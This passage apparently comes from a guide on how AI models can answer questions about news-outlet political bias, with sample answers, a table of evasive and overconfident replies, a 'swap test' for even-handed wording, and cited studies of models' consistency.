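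For a state-controlled newspaper, the answer can be shorter still, because the user can check who controls it:

Yes. People's Daily is the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, and it presents the party's position.

A panel's score would add nothing to that. The relevant norm is that a newspaper should be independent of the people it covers, and a party newspaper does not claim to be.

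The New York Times is harder because measures agree on its direction but not on how far it leans. The answer also depends on what someone reads. Among the pieces that Ad Fontes Media had rated most recently by November 2026, six from the US politics section averaged −6.6 and seven opinion pieces averaged −9.5, on a scale from −42 to +42. Eight from other news sections, such as business and health, averaged −0.5. These are small samples, but they suggest that someone who reads the paper for its health reporting will meet little of the slant. For a general question, a model could write:

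The Times leans left, including in its news pages, but measures differ on how far. In 2022, people who read its news without seeing the paper's name placed it at −1.32 on AllSides' scale from −9 (left) to +9 (right). Ad Fontes Media, which bases its centre on the positions of elected US officials, scores the whole paper at −7.82 on a scale from −42 to +42. Budak and colleagues found its 2013 articles only slightly more favourable to Democrats, while Groseclose and Milyo found that its choice of sources was closer to the average Democrat's than to the centre of Congress. Democrats also trust the paper far more than Republicans do. None of these figures measures accuracy. There is roughly an 85% chance that a new blind panel would place its news left of centre, and a result to the right would be a good reason to revise this answer.

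Many local newspapers have no ratings at all. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* cover more than 35,000 sources, whose publishers account for over 95% of online engagement with news, but a county weekly can easily be in the remainder. A model that can search the web can still read a sample of the newspaper, as AllSides' reviewers would. Here the newspaper and the figures are invented:

Nobody seems to have measured the Harlow Ledger's slant, and a search found no rating or reader survey. Its 40 most recent local stories contain little about national politics. Eleven of them cover the quarry company, the county's largest employer, and none of the eleven quotes a critic. That may mean the paper goes easy on the company, but the evidence is weak. A better test would be to compare the paper's report of the company's pollution fine with the court record.

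"Weak" is a fair description, because if an impartial newspaper quotes a critic in one such story out of five, it will still publish eleven in a row without one about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹). A model could also guess the Ledger's politics from the local vote, since Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspapers' politics tend to match their readers'. It would have to label that as a guess based on similar newspapers, because the pattern is too loose to predict much about any single paper.

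Some users assume the answer in their question, for example by asking why Reuters is so biased against Republicans. The model should check the assumption before explaining it:

Blind AllSides panels in July 2025 and March 2026 both placed Reuters in the political centre. Republicans in the July panel put it slightly to the left, so other people share that impression. A particular story could still be unfair. Which story prompted the question?

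Others ask for one word. For the Times, "yes" on its own could sound like an accusation, but a few more words fix this:

Yes, in the sense that it leans left. That doesn't mean its reporting is inaccurate.

A model shouldn't give a yes or no that the evidence can't support. AllSides found that about 40% of respondents placed the libertarian magazine Reason on the left and 40% on the right, so its score of −0.02 in May 2026 doesn't justify a clear "no" when someone asks whether it is biased. A short and honest reply would be that readers are split on which way it leans.

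Each of these answers could go wrong in either direction:

| Question | Evasive version | Overconfident version |
|---|---|---|
| Is MS NOW biased? | "Some viewers think so, and others disagree." This is false balance, because every group in the panel placed it on the left. | "Yes, so its reporting can't be trusted." This treats slant as inaccuracy. |
| Is the New York Times biased? | "All media outlets have some bias." This would be equally true of any outlet, so it tells the user nothing about the Times. | "Yes, it is extremely left-wing." This gives a size without a benchmark, and several measures contradict it. |
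| Is the Harlow Ledger biased? | "It's hard to say." This leaves out what the model found by reading the paper. | "No, it's a neutral local paper." This treats the lack of a rating as evidence of neutrality. |
| Why is Reuters so biased? | "Media bias is a complex issue." This neither accepts the assumption nor corrects it. | "Because most journalists are liberals." This explains a bias without checking that it exists. |
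| Is the Times biased? Just say yes or no. | "That can't be answered with a yes or no." The direction is well supported, so the user could have had it. | "Yes." The user may take this as a finding that the paper is unfair. |

### The swap test

A model can follow the procedure and still favor one side in its choice of words. One check is whether it would give the same answer about an outlet with the opposite politics and matching evidence. The idea comes from psychology, where Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that people judge with less bias when prompted to consider possibilities that contradict their beliefs. Michael and colleagues call this one of the most useful general remedies for human overconfidence.

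The MS NOW answer is easy to test, because the same survey covered The Daily Wire, a conservative site. The panel placed it at +3.5, and every group put it right of centre. A model that wrote "MS NOW favours the left" should also write "The Daily Wire favours the right". If it wrote "The Daily Wire is a far-right site", it would be using stronger words for the outlet that scored closer to the centre.

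In July 2025, a blind panel rated PBS NewsHour at −2.94 and One America News Network (OANN) at +3.13, almost equally far from zero. AllSides labels PBS Lean Left and OANN Right because its cut-off between "Lean" and the stronger label is 3. Democrats rated PBS Lean Left and OANN Right, while Republicans rated PBS Left and OANN Lean Right. A model that called PBS "slightly left" and OANN "hard right" on this evidence would fail the test.

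If the model has other evidence that separates the networks, it can describe them in different words, as long as it tells the user why. Groseclose and Milyo, for example, placed PBS NewsHour close to the centre of Congress. If the difference is that one network has published more false stories, that belongs in a separate sentence about accuracy.

The evidence about real left-leaning and right-leaning outlets rarely matches, so a developer can test a model with invented findings. The developer writes a list of findings about a left-leaning newspaper, then makes a copy that names a right-leaning newspaper and reverses the political direction of each finding. The developer gives the model each list in a separate conversation. The two replies should be the same except for the names and directions. Any other difference, beyond the usual variation between replies, comes from the model's response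 to those names and directions, since nothing else changed.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran a similar test on 50 pairs of political subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked models to argue for and against each subject, and had GPT-5.5 judge whether both subjects in a pair got the same kind of language. Among the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest for consistent language, at 47.4%. GPT-5.5 itself scored 38.0%. Requests for arguments invite stronger rhetoric than a question about a newspaper would, and the scores depend on how strict the judge is. Still, the results suggest that a model's word choice needs checking.

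A model can pass the swap test by being equally vague about everyone, so Phan and colleagues also scored how helpful each reply was. When they gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the language became more consistent, but the replies became less helpful by about the same amount. Training a small model for both consistency and helpfulness worked better, raising consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. For questions about outlets, the equivalent is to require both swapped replies to state the direction of the outlet's bias in the first sentence.

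The test should also cover loaded questions. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. In 22.3% of pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one country. A model could treat news outlets just as inconsistently, by challenging the premise of "Why is CNN so biased?" but simply answering "Why is Fox News so biased?"

### Length and the choice of evidence

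The sample answer about the Times is about 150 words long, which is more than many users will want. Its first sentence, at 15 words, answers the question and includes the main uncertainty. A voice assistant could stop there and give the evidence if the user asked. A model shouldn't save space by dropping the benchmark and keeping the number. A user who hears only "The Times scores −7.82" can't tell whether that is a little or a lot.

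The other objection, that choosing the evidence is itself a judgement, is correct. Phan and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways a model can favour a side while seeming objective. A model could make The Bulwark sound extreme by quoting the March panel's −6.57, or moderate by quoting the May panel's −1.60. Both figures are real, come from the same organisation and are less than a year old.

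Simple rules limit how far a model can pick evidence to suit its answer. Before it sees the results, the model can decide what to quote, such as the latest rating or study of each kind that has a published method. If two recent results from the same source conflict, it should give both. It should also include the strongest result against its own answer. Someone still has to choose the rules, and quoting the latest result will sometimes mean quoting an odd one, as it would have for the Journal's opinion pages in September 2025.

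If the model names each source and benchmark, a user can at least dispute the choice or ask what it left out. For the Times, an honest reply would mention Larcinese and colleagues' study of unemployment coverage, which put the newspaper near the middle.
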